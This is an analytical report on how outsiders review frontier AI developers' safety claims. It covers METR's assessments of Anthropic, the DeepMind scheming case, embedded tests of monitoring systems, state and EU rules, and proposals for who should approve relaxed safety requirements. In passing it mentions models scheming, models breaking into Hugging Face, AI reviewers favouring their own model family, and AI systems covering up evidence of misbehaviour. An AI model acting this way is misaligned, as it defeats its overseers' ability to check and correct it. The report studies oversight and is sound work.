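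Since 2025, outside reviewers of AI developers' safety claims have had very different amounts of contact with those developers. One team worked almost entirely from published documents, while another spent eleven weeks at the company it was assessing.

### A review from published documents

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the assessment of six outside reviewers, who each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

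The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They then worked out what it covered, drew up their own list of ways a model used inside Google could cause severe harm, and searched the argument for doubts that could overturn it. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work.

DeepMind had argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was aware of its own situation and as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers objected mainly to the claim that severe harm requires such stealth. DeepMind had based this claim partly on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. It cited "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found neither in the paper.

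The reviewers also gave two counterexamples in which ordinary mistakes did great damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused more than $1 billion in losses in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, but this example is weaker because the reviewers' own definition of severe financial harm starts at $1 billion.

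The reviewers had to supply a definition because DeepMind's paper gave none. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, how long the safety case would stay valid, or whether Google had relied on it when releasing the model. They praised DeepMind for publishing such a clearly structured argument, which had made the review possible.

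Outsiders can therefore find serious gaps in an argument without special access, but they cannot tell whether the company has unpublished evidence that would fill them. Google may or may not have carried out the hazard analyses that the reviewers looked for.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions. In March 2026, METR reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. It examined all five redactions and judged that disclosing the passages would have done some harm to Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk (METR, 2026).

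METR criticised Anthropic despite working with it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and other problems.

The terms of these reviews also affect how much readers can infer from them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed a review, readers might never have heard of it.

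METR's most thorough review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a METR summary saying that Anthropic also shared forecasts of a future model's results.

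Even with this much access, METR could not settle how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities, the best estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

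### The disagreement over a factor of two

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

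The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97. But the margin of error was wide, so the estimate gave little indication of whether the true figure was above or below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But it disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes her as saying that METR's findings, read alongside Anthropic's safety policy, made it look as if the company had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

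On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have influenced the conclusion, but the timing alone does not prove it.

### What the public could not see

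Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

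Anthropic's reason is serious, because helping competitors move faster could increase the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret, and the redaction serves both purposes. News organisations such as AP (2026) could report the twofold estimate, but their readers could not check most of the evidence behind it.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. She wanted outside scientists to be able to form their own view of the evidence, trusting evaluators only not to lie. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, although METR was unusually open about the size of the gap.

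The redaction problem also arises at other companies. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR prepared a private report for each of the four companies whose internal AI agents it covered: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence would appear in the public report.

### Reviewers inside the building

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or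 look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

A third followed in the autumn, when one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. These are useful results from so few people, and published documents would not reveal faults of this kind. The results do not yet show how an embedded evaluator fares in a dispute over whether to release a product.

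In October 2026 Anthropic began a longer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It is hard for reviewers to be operationally independent while using the company's equipment and workspace, since the company could end the arrangement by taking them back.

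Giving outside reviewers access also creates security risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR (2026) reports two incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nothing sensitive was obtained in either case.

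Precautions against leaks can weaken a review. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts what it learns about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. This protects the developer's secrets, but fewer colleagues can question the researchers' judgement.

### Who would choose, pay and publish

Several proposals would turn these one-off arrangements into a regular system. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation rather than mainly a particular system. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

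To check the filter, a lower-level auditor might test the version the developer supplied and accept the developer's word that customers use the same one. A higher-level auditor would check the live settings, the record of changes and the minutes of the meeting that approved them. The proposal recommends AAL-1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, so an auditor cannot yet rule out that a determined company has deceived it.

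Homewood and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A reviewer could break the framework into separate controls and check each one. For requirement A, the controls might include running the test on the current version of the filter and getting the right person to approve the result. Staff sometimes tell such reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management, though others may censor themselves.

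The paper describes three versions of the review. In the most demanding, a large accounting firm and subject experts examine everything from policies to code every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. In the least demanding, an accounting firm reads documents such as published policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. This version could give the public a false sense of security, because the reviewer would be unlikely to discover that a filter had been relaxed.

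| | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Homewood and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer | The company, under standard terms meant to stop it shopping for a lenient auditor | The company | The company, which hosts evaluators on agreed terms |
| Who pays | Often the company, though the proposal urges a search for alternatives | The company, with fees that usually rise with the time spent | Depends on the terms; METR took no payment for its November assessment |
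| What the reviewer sees | Model internals, training, governance records and staff, depending on the level | Anything from published policies to code | What employees in similar roles see |
| Who controls publication | The auditor reports in a standard format, with a summary or redacted version for the public | The company can choose anything from silence to a detailed report | The evaluator reports at least quarterly, and the developer may redact sensitive information |
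| Power to block | None directly, but government buyers could insist on an audit | Only if the company agrees to delay actions until it complies | None, but the evaluator can escalate concerns |

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions for making them credible. Shared minimum conditions strengthen an evaluator's position in negotiations. If one evaluator refuses to let a developer veto its report, the developer can look for another that will, unless the others have also agreed to refuse. However, these conditions apply only to the evaluation and don't give the evaluator a say in the release.

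In all of these designs, the company still makes the decision after the reviewer's assessment. A company's voluntary promise to delay comes closest to giving the reviewer a veto, but the company can withdraw that promise.

### A small pool of experts

Few organisations have the skills for this work, and many are small. Tech Policy Press warns that small assessors can easily become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate. METR avoids the most direct form of this dependence by relying mainly on donations, taking no money from AI companies and refusing donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it has enough money to risk displeasing a developer. However, it accepts large numbers of free tokens (units of use) for the companies' models.

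A reviewer's personal finances are harder to separate from the developer's. Many people who understand how frontier developers work learned this by working for one, and these companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. It is unclear how many potential reviewers still own shares. A reviewer with $500,000 of a developer's shares would lose $10,000 if an unwelcome finding lowered the price by 2%. Selling the shares would remove that financial interest, but the reviewer might still have friends at the company or hope to work there again.

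*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. But the field changes so fast that experts' knowledge can go out of date while they wait. If METR is right that Anthropic has made about as much progress in the past year as it used to make in two, an expert who leaves the company and waits a year before reviewing it will have missed a great deal.

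The same people and organisations also appear in several roles. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised Anthropic's security amendment while working at Redwood Research, is now on METR's list of technical staff. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI helped to write all three proposals in the table, and staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*. This overlap isn't evidence of bias, and people who have done the work are likely to write better standards for it. But they also have an interest in how much auditing the standards require, and a reviewer's mistakes are less likely to be noticed if most of the people qualified to spot them are colleagues.

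### Could an AI model do the review?

An AI model could ease the shortage by reading far more evidence than a small team can. If the filter produces 10,000 borderline cases, a person who checks 200 a day would need 50 working days, while a model could review them in hours. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests using a model to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly.

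Outside reviewers already rely on AI models, including those of the company under review. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the November assessment, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. Using a developer's model to add up computing costs is fairly safe because a person can repeat the sum, but asking the model whether its developer's safeguards are good enough is much riskier.

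A model acting as reviewer has no salary or shares, but it would do badly on the other measures of independence. Its developer trained it, can retrain it, and decides when to withdraw it. Ordinary training could teach the model to share the company's view of what counts as hazardous, even if the developer never tried to rig the review. The model might also show self-preference, rating work by its own family of models above equally good work by another family.

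Shared blind spots could matter as much as favouritism. At the loose setting, the filter misses 100 of 10,000 hazardous requests. A reviewing model that catches 90% of hazardous requests in general would find 90 of those 100 if its errors were independent of the filter's. If the same company trained both on similar examples, the reviewer might overlook most of the same requests and find only 10. The measured miss rate would then be 0.1% instead of 1%, and the filter would seem to meet requirement A.

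An evaluator can test for both problems. It could remove the developers' names from a set of safety reports, use models from several companies to grade them, and have human experts grade a random sample. The experts would need to grade the reports before seeing any model's grades. If the developer's own model gave higher grades than the other models, it might be biased, or it might interpret the reports more accurately. If its grades were also higher than the experts', and only for reports on its own model family, self-preference would be the likelier explanation.

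Using a competitor's model instead brings in the competitor's interests, and models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. It would be safer to use several models from different companies and have people recheck a random sample of the results, as in the Gujarat trial. METR has warned about AI systems covering up evidence of misbehaviour, so reviewers should also keep the original records where any model that analyses them can't alter or delete them.

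### Following a rule and changing it

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether a safety framework, and the way the company applies it, can control the risk. The difference matters when a developer wants to relax a requirement. A compliance reviewer should report a breach if the developer releases the filter at its loose setting while requirement A is still 99.9%, but the same filter complies if the developer first amends A to 99.0%.

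Compliance reviews are therefore most useful for catching less visible ways of relaxing a requirement, such as making a test easier or changing settings after testing. They can also establish whether the company followed its own procedure for amendments. But they offer little protection against an amendment that the right people approved for a bad reason.

In its review of Anthropic's August report, METR considered the risk low but also thought the company might have crossed its early warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, so a good threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low. Low risk at that point is therefore not enough to show that the threshold was too low, though a developer could use it to argue for raising the threshold.

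The two questions also suit different people. Working closely with the engineers helps an evaluator measure the filter's errors, but it doesn't give the evaluator the authority to decide how many are acceptable. An embedded evaluator could measure the error rates, and a separate body that didn't need the developer's invitation could judge the proposed change.

The second body would still depend on the first one's report. If it received only a public version like METR's in November, it would have to decide without most of the best evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. A body that judges relaxations would also need the full report, with the same security precautions.

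## What do laws and proposals say about who decides?

The main American and European rules on advanced AI don't require a developer to get anyone else's agreement before relaxing its own safety framework. Three American states require large developers to publish a change and the reasons for it, and one of them will also require a yearly audit. The European Commission can intervene once it learns of a change. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that six companies made in September 2026, adds outside auditors but gives them no say in the decision.

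| Rule | What the developer publishes after a change | Who chooses the outside reviewer | Independence required | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The new framework and a justification, within 30 days | No audit required | None | Seek up to $1 million per violation in court |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No audit required | None | Make rules, and seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
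| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | The same as in California | The developer | No financial interest in either direction, and no pay that depends on the result | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary, where the risk calls for one; regulators get the full text | The developer | Evaluators must be independent, but some models are exempt | Evaluate, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer |
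| White House Accord | No announced requirement | The developer | The auditor must come from outside | Nothing binding |

### Thirty days to explain

SB 53 covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but no official has to approve either.

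The developer of the chatbot filter could therefore lower requirement A from 99.9% to 99.0% on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. By then, customers would have been using the looser filter for four weeks. The developer is also the first to judge whether the change is "material", which the law does not define (DLA Piper, 2025). Anthropic considered the exclusion of some insiders from its security standard a minor change, but a critic disagreed.

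California's legislators chose this light approach deliberately. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislators wrote that they wanted more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

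MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the requirements of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as nearly identical to those of the other two state laws. The main difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can adopt rules to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office might define which changes count as material, or list what a justification must contain. It is less clear that the office could make developers wait for approval, because the power to implement an Act does not usually include the power to add a veto that the Act lacks.

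The federal government may also challenge the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the president has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Breaking a requirement or amending it

The states treat a developer's breach of its own framework much more severely than an amendment to it. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the enacted text of SB 53, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that fails to comply with its framework. A developer that loosened the filter without amending requirement A would risk that penalty. If it amended A first, it would only have to explain why.

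This difference gives companies a reason to relax requirements openly, which is better than quietly reinterpreting them or accepting a lower pass mark. It also lets an outsider settle some disputes about wording. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which safeguards its framework required for a new coding model. If California's Attorney General took such a dispute to court, a judge would decide whether the company had complied. But only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and a ruling would come long after the release.

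A company can reduce this risk by writing a vaguer framework, or one that lets its executives grant exceptions. An exception granted this way would comply with the framework. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but does not set the thresholds.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer at the $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty in California is less than one day's revenue. New York's legislature originally set limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then reduced both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The publicity from a lawsuit might worry a developer more than the penalty.

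The laws are stricter than some developers about risks that a rival's model also poses. OpenAI's framework lets it lower a safeguard when a rival releases a similar model without one. California and Illinois exclude information from "catastrophic risk" if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). Dangerous help therefore still counts as a risk when the only other source is a rival's foundation model. However, neither state forbids developers from including a clause about rivals in their frameworks.

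### The Illinois audit

Disclosure alone leaves the public to judge whether a company is keeping its promises. The law firm Akerman compares this to "buyer beware" and notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify compliance. Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

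Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

These rules cover auditors' pay but not their selection or tenure, so the developer can respond to an unwelcome report by hiring a different auditor the next year. The Act also does not specify whether fees for other work, such as advice on writing the framework, count as a financial interest. Gujarat's reform of pollution audits went further by also taking the choice of auditor away from the plants.

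The auditor has a stronger right to information, covering all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking, which would make it harder for them to check figures later.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviation and the reasons for it. The report must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The assessment of authority is the part most relevant to who decides. If a product manager ignored a safety manager's objection to relaxing requirement A, the auditor would have grounds to mention it. But the audit covers compliance, so a developer that amends A and publishes a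 weak justification on time should still pass.

State officials might not see the full audit report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. If these officials request access to the report, the developer may also redact the copy it gives them. The Act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report. Legislators apparently expected officials to hold some, though, because another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests.

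From January 2027, large developers will also need to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers the company's addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models, so filing it is not the same as getting a safety licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A developer that follows the code must give the Commission's AI Office its unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days. Each update comes with a change log explaining how and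 why the framework changed.

The public may see less under the EU's code than in California, where the public gets a justification that no official has to assess. EU officials receive a fuller account, but the public may never read it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has the developer publish summaries of its framework and model reports "as necessary".

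Under METR's template, the developer decides whether the risk from a model is acceptable and releases the model only if it is. Independent outside evaluators get access to the most capable versions of a model, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether a model qualifies for this exception.

The template's requirement for strong security against theft can lapse without anyone deciding to relax it. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But a company can therefore end this requirement for its rivals' models by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

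Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The filter's developer could still lower requirement A without asking the Commission first, but the AI Office would receive the developer's reasons within days and could demand a stricter filter. None of the other four rules comes as close to an outside veto, though this one works only if the Commission has enough staff to read the updates and is willing to act on them.

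### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it sets no dates.

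The White House announced on 3 December that, by the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

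Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the whole arrangement is voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The announcement's only condition for the auditors' independence is that they be external. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and might gain from stricter entry rules.

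The board committees could matter more than the auditors, because directors can overrule a chief executive. But so far the companies have promised only that the committees will review compliance, not that they will decide whether to relax a requirement.

The Accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because it is a voluntary promise. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act only if the federal document requires equivalent third-party audits.

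### Leaving the decision with developers

There are four main proposals for who should decide in future. The first would keep the present American arrangement, in which developers decide, disclose their decisions and pay for the harm they cause.

The best argument for letting developers decide and publish their reasons is that safety requirements for AI are still partly guesswork. A developer that finds a fault in its own test can correct it the same day. If the test were written into law, every company might have to keep using it until the law changed. Publishing the reasons allows researchers, customers and investors to object, and liability gives the developer a financial reason to listen. OpenAI supports this approach, and MultiState reports that the company has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a national standard. Its support is informed, but OpenAI would keep its power to decide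 under this approach.

The main objection is that many people at risk are not buyers and cannot protect themselves by reading a justification. Someone who catches a disease that an attacker made with a chatbot's help may never have used the chatbot. Liability may not help that person much either. Illinois rules out private lawsuits for violations of its Act, so a victim would have to rely on ordinary injury law and trace the attack to a particular model's answers.

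Liability can also make disclosure less informative. A victim's lawyer could use a company's published justification for relaxing a safety requirement as evidence. A company that foresees this will have its own lawyers write the justification, and readers may learn less from it.

### An internal body that leadership cannot overrule

A developer could instead give an internal committee or safety officer the power to refuse a relaxation, with no appeal to the chief executive. This would require no new law. This body could see everything the engineers see, meet within days and keep commercial secrets inside the company. OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee, which can stop a release, already has part of this power.

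The August 2025 version of METR's template includes an outside check for models that could more than double the speed of AI researchers' work. Before using such a model internally, the developer would write a safety case, and both a governance board and a third-party organisation would have to approve it. METR offers this as example language that a company could put in its own rules, not as a recommendation.

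Those rules are weak because the company can usually change them. If the committee refuses to lower requirement A, leadership can replace its members, cut its budget or amend the policy that gave it a veto. Leadership could also reinterpret "hazardous" and argue that the committee has nothing to decide. To be effective, the committee would need the authority to approve changes to its own powers and rule on disputed interpretations. An agreement with a state attorney general, such as the one OpenAI made in 2025, makes such protections harder to withdraw.

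Even a fully protected committee would answer to few people. Its members could block a useful product or accept a serious risk to the public, and nobody outside the company could vote them out.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for clients. The government would supervise the regulators and could revoke their licences.

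In the filter example, a government might cap the number of hazardous requests that a chatbot may answer per million. A private regulator could allow the developer to lower requirement A if identity checks on users kept the total below that cap. Private regulators could pay enough to recruit experts and could update their methods quickly. Competition would also reward regulators that found cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety.

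Developers would choose their regulator, as bond issuers choose a rating agency, and might prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That could work for the filter's error rates, which the government could test every month, but it would work badly for rare disasters. If one developer's loose filter leads to a disaster about once every 93 years, as in the earlier example, a regulator with five such clients would expect one about every 19 years. The regulator could therefore be too lenient for a long time before the government could tell from its record.

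SB 813, a bill introduced in the California Senate in 2025, would have had the Attorney General approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

This reward would have given developers a strong reason to take part. But it would also have made a lenient regulator more harmful, because victims would have found it harder to sue over a model that should not have been certified. Hadfield and Clark's basic scheme would let a government leave liability in place as a second safeguard.

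The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

### A public authority

A public authority could set requirement A itself or approve each developer's proposed changes to it. The strongest argument for this is that the same rule would bind every competitor. That would weaken Anthropic's competitive reason for dropping its promise to pause, at least with respect to rivals in the authority's territory. A public authority could also give the people exposed to a risk some influence over it, through elections, public consultation and the courts.

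A law could limit the wait for approval by requiring developers to announce a relaxation 30 days before it takes effect, instead of explaining it up to 30 days afterwards. The change would go ahead unless the authority objected during that time.

Critics doubt that an authority would know enough to use this power well. California and Illinois assign most of the work under their laws to emergency management agencies, which have little reason to employ experts on AI models. New York's financial regulator has supervised cybersecurity for almost a decade, but cybersecurity is only part of the expertise needed. An authority that depended on developers for expertise could miss safety problems, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing in certifying the 737 MAX.

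Independent funding is easier to arrange. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act. The state sets the amount, so no single company can cut off the agency's funding after an unwelcome decision.

A public authority can also be secretive. The US government has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, linked to an executive order of June 2026. In a coalition letter to President Trump, ARI (2026) and other advocates urged the administration to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were also unhappy about the secrecy. If officials use unpublished criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether they treat a large company more leniently than a small one. A public authority is therefore not guaranteed to be accountable unless it publishes its rules and decisions.

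### How the proposals compare

| Who decides | Expertise | Speed | Accountability | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, with disclosure and liability | Highest | Immediate | To the public and the courts, but only afterwards | The company already judges its own case |
| An internal body with a final refusal | High, with full access | Days | To directors or trustees, with little public control | High if leadership controls members, pay or powers |
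| A licensed private regulator | Potentially high, if it can pay for experts and gets access | Days or weeks | To the government that licenses it | High if developers choose among regulators |
| A public authority | Probably lowest at first | Slowest, unless the law sets deadlines | To legislators, courts and voters, if its decisions are public | Pressure from both industry and politicians |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has yet tried the last two arrangements on relaxations of AI safety requirements. The proposals can also be combined. For example, an internal body could handle routine changes, a public authority could approve those that could kill many people, and an auditor like the one in Illinois could check whether the company had honoured the internal body's refusals.

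### Disagreements about facts and about rights

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Supporters of developer discretion expect publicity and lawsuits to restrain companies, while critics expect delay and small penalties to weaken both. Supporters of private regulators think a government can detect a lenient regulator in time. Evidence could narrow these disagreements. From 2028, for example, researchers could examine whether Illinois developers change auditors more often after critical reports. But they would lack a clean comparison group, because the same companies operate in every state.

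Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose all sides agreed that each extra hazardous request causes so little harm on average that relaxing requirement A is the better repair overall. Someone who cares only about the overall outcome would let the developer relax A, because the developer would make the right choice. Someone who believes that a company may not expose strangers to a deadly risk without their consent, or their representatives' consent, would still object to the developer making that choice.

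If a public authority made more mistakes than developers did, the first person would prefer to leave the decision with developers. The second might still choose the authority and try to improve it.

When sensible estimates of the harm from relaxing an AI safety requirement differ widely, somebody has to decide whether the developer must show that relaxing it is safe or opponents must show that it is dangerous. Better data would narrow the range of estimates, but it cannot settle who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime.

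Legislators in California and Illinois have already made one choice of this kind by defining which risks are catastrophic. A risk qualifies if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Below that threshold, the framework laws let developers decide how much risk other people should bear, subject to other applicable laws.
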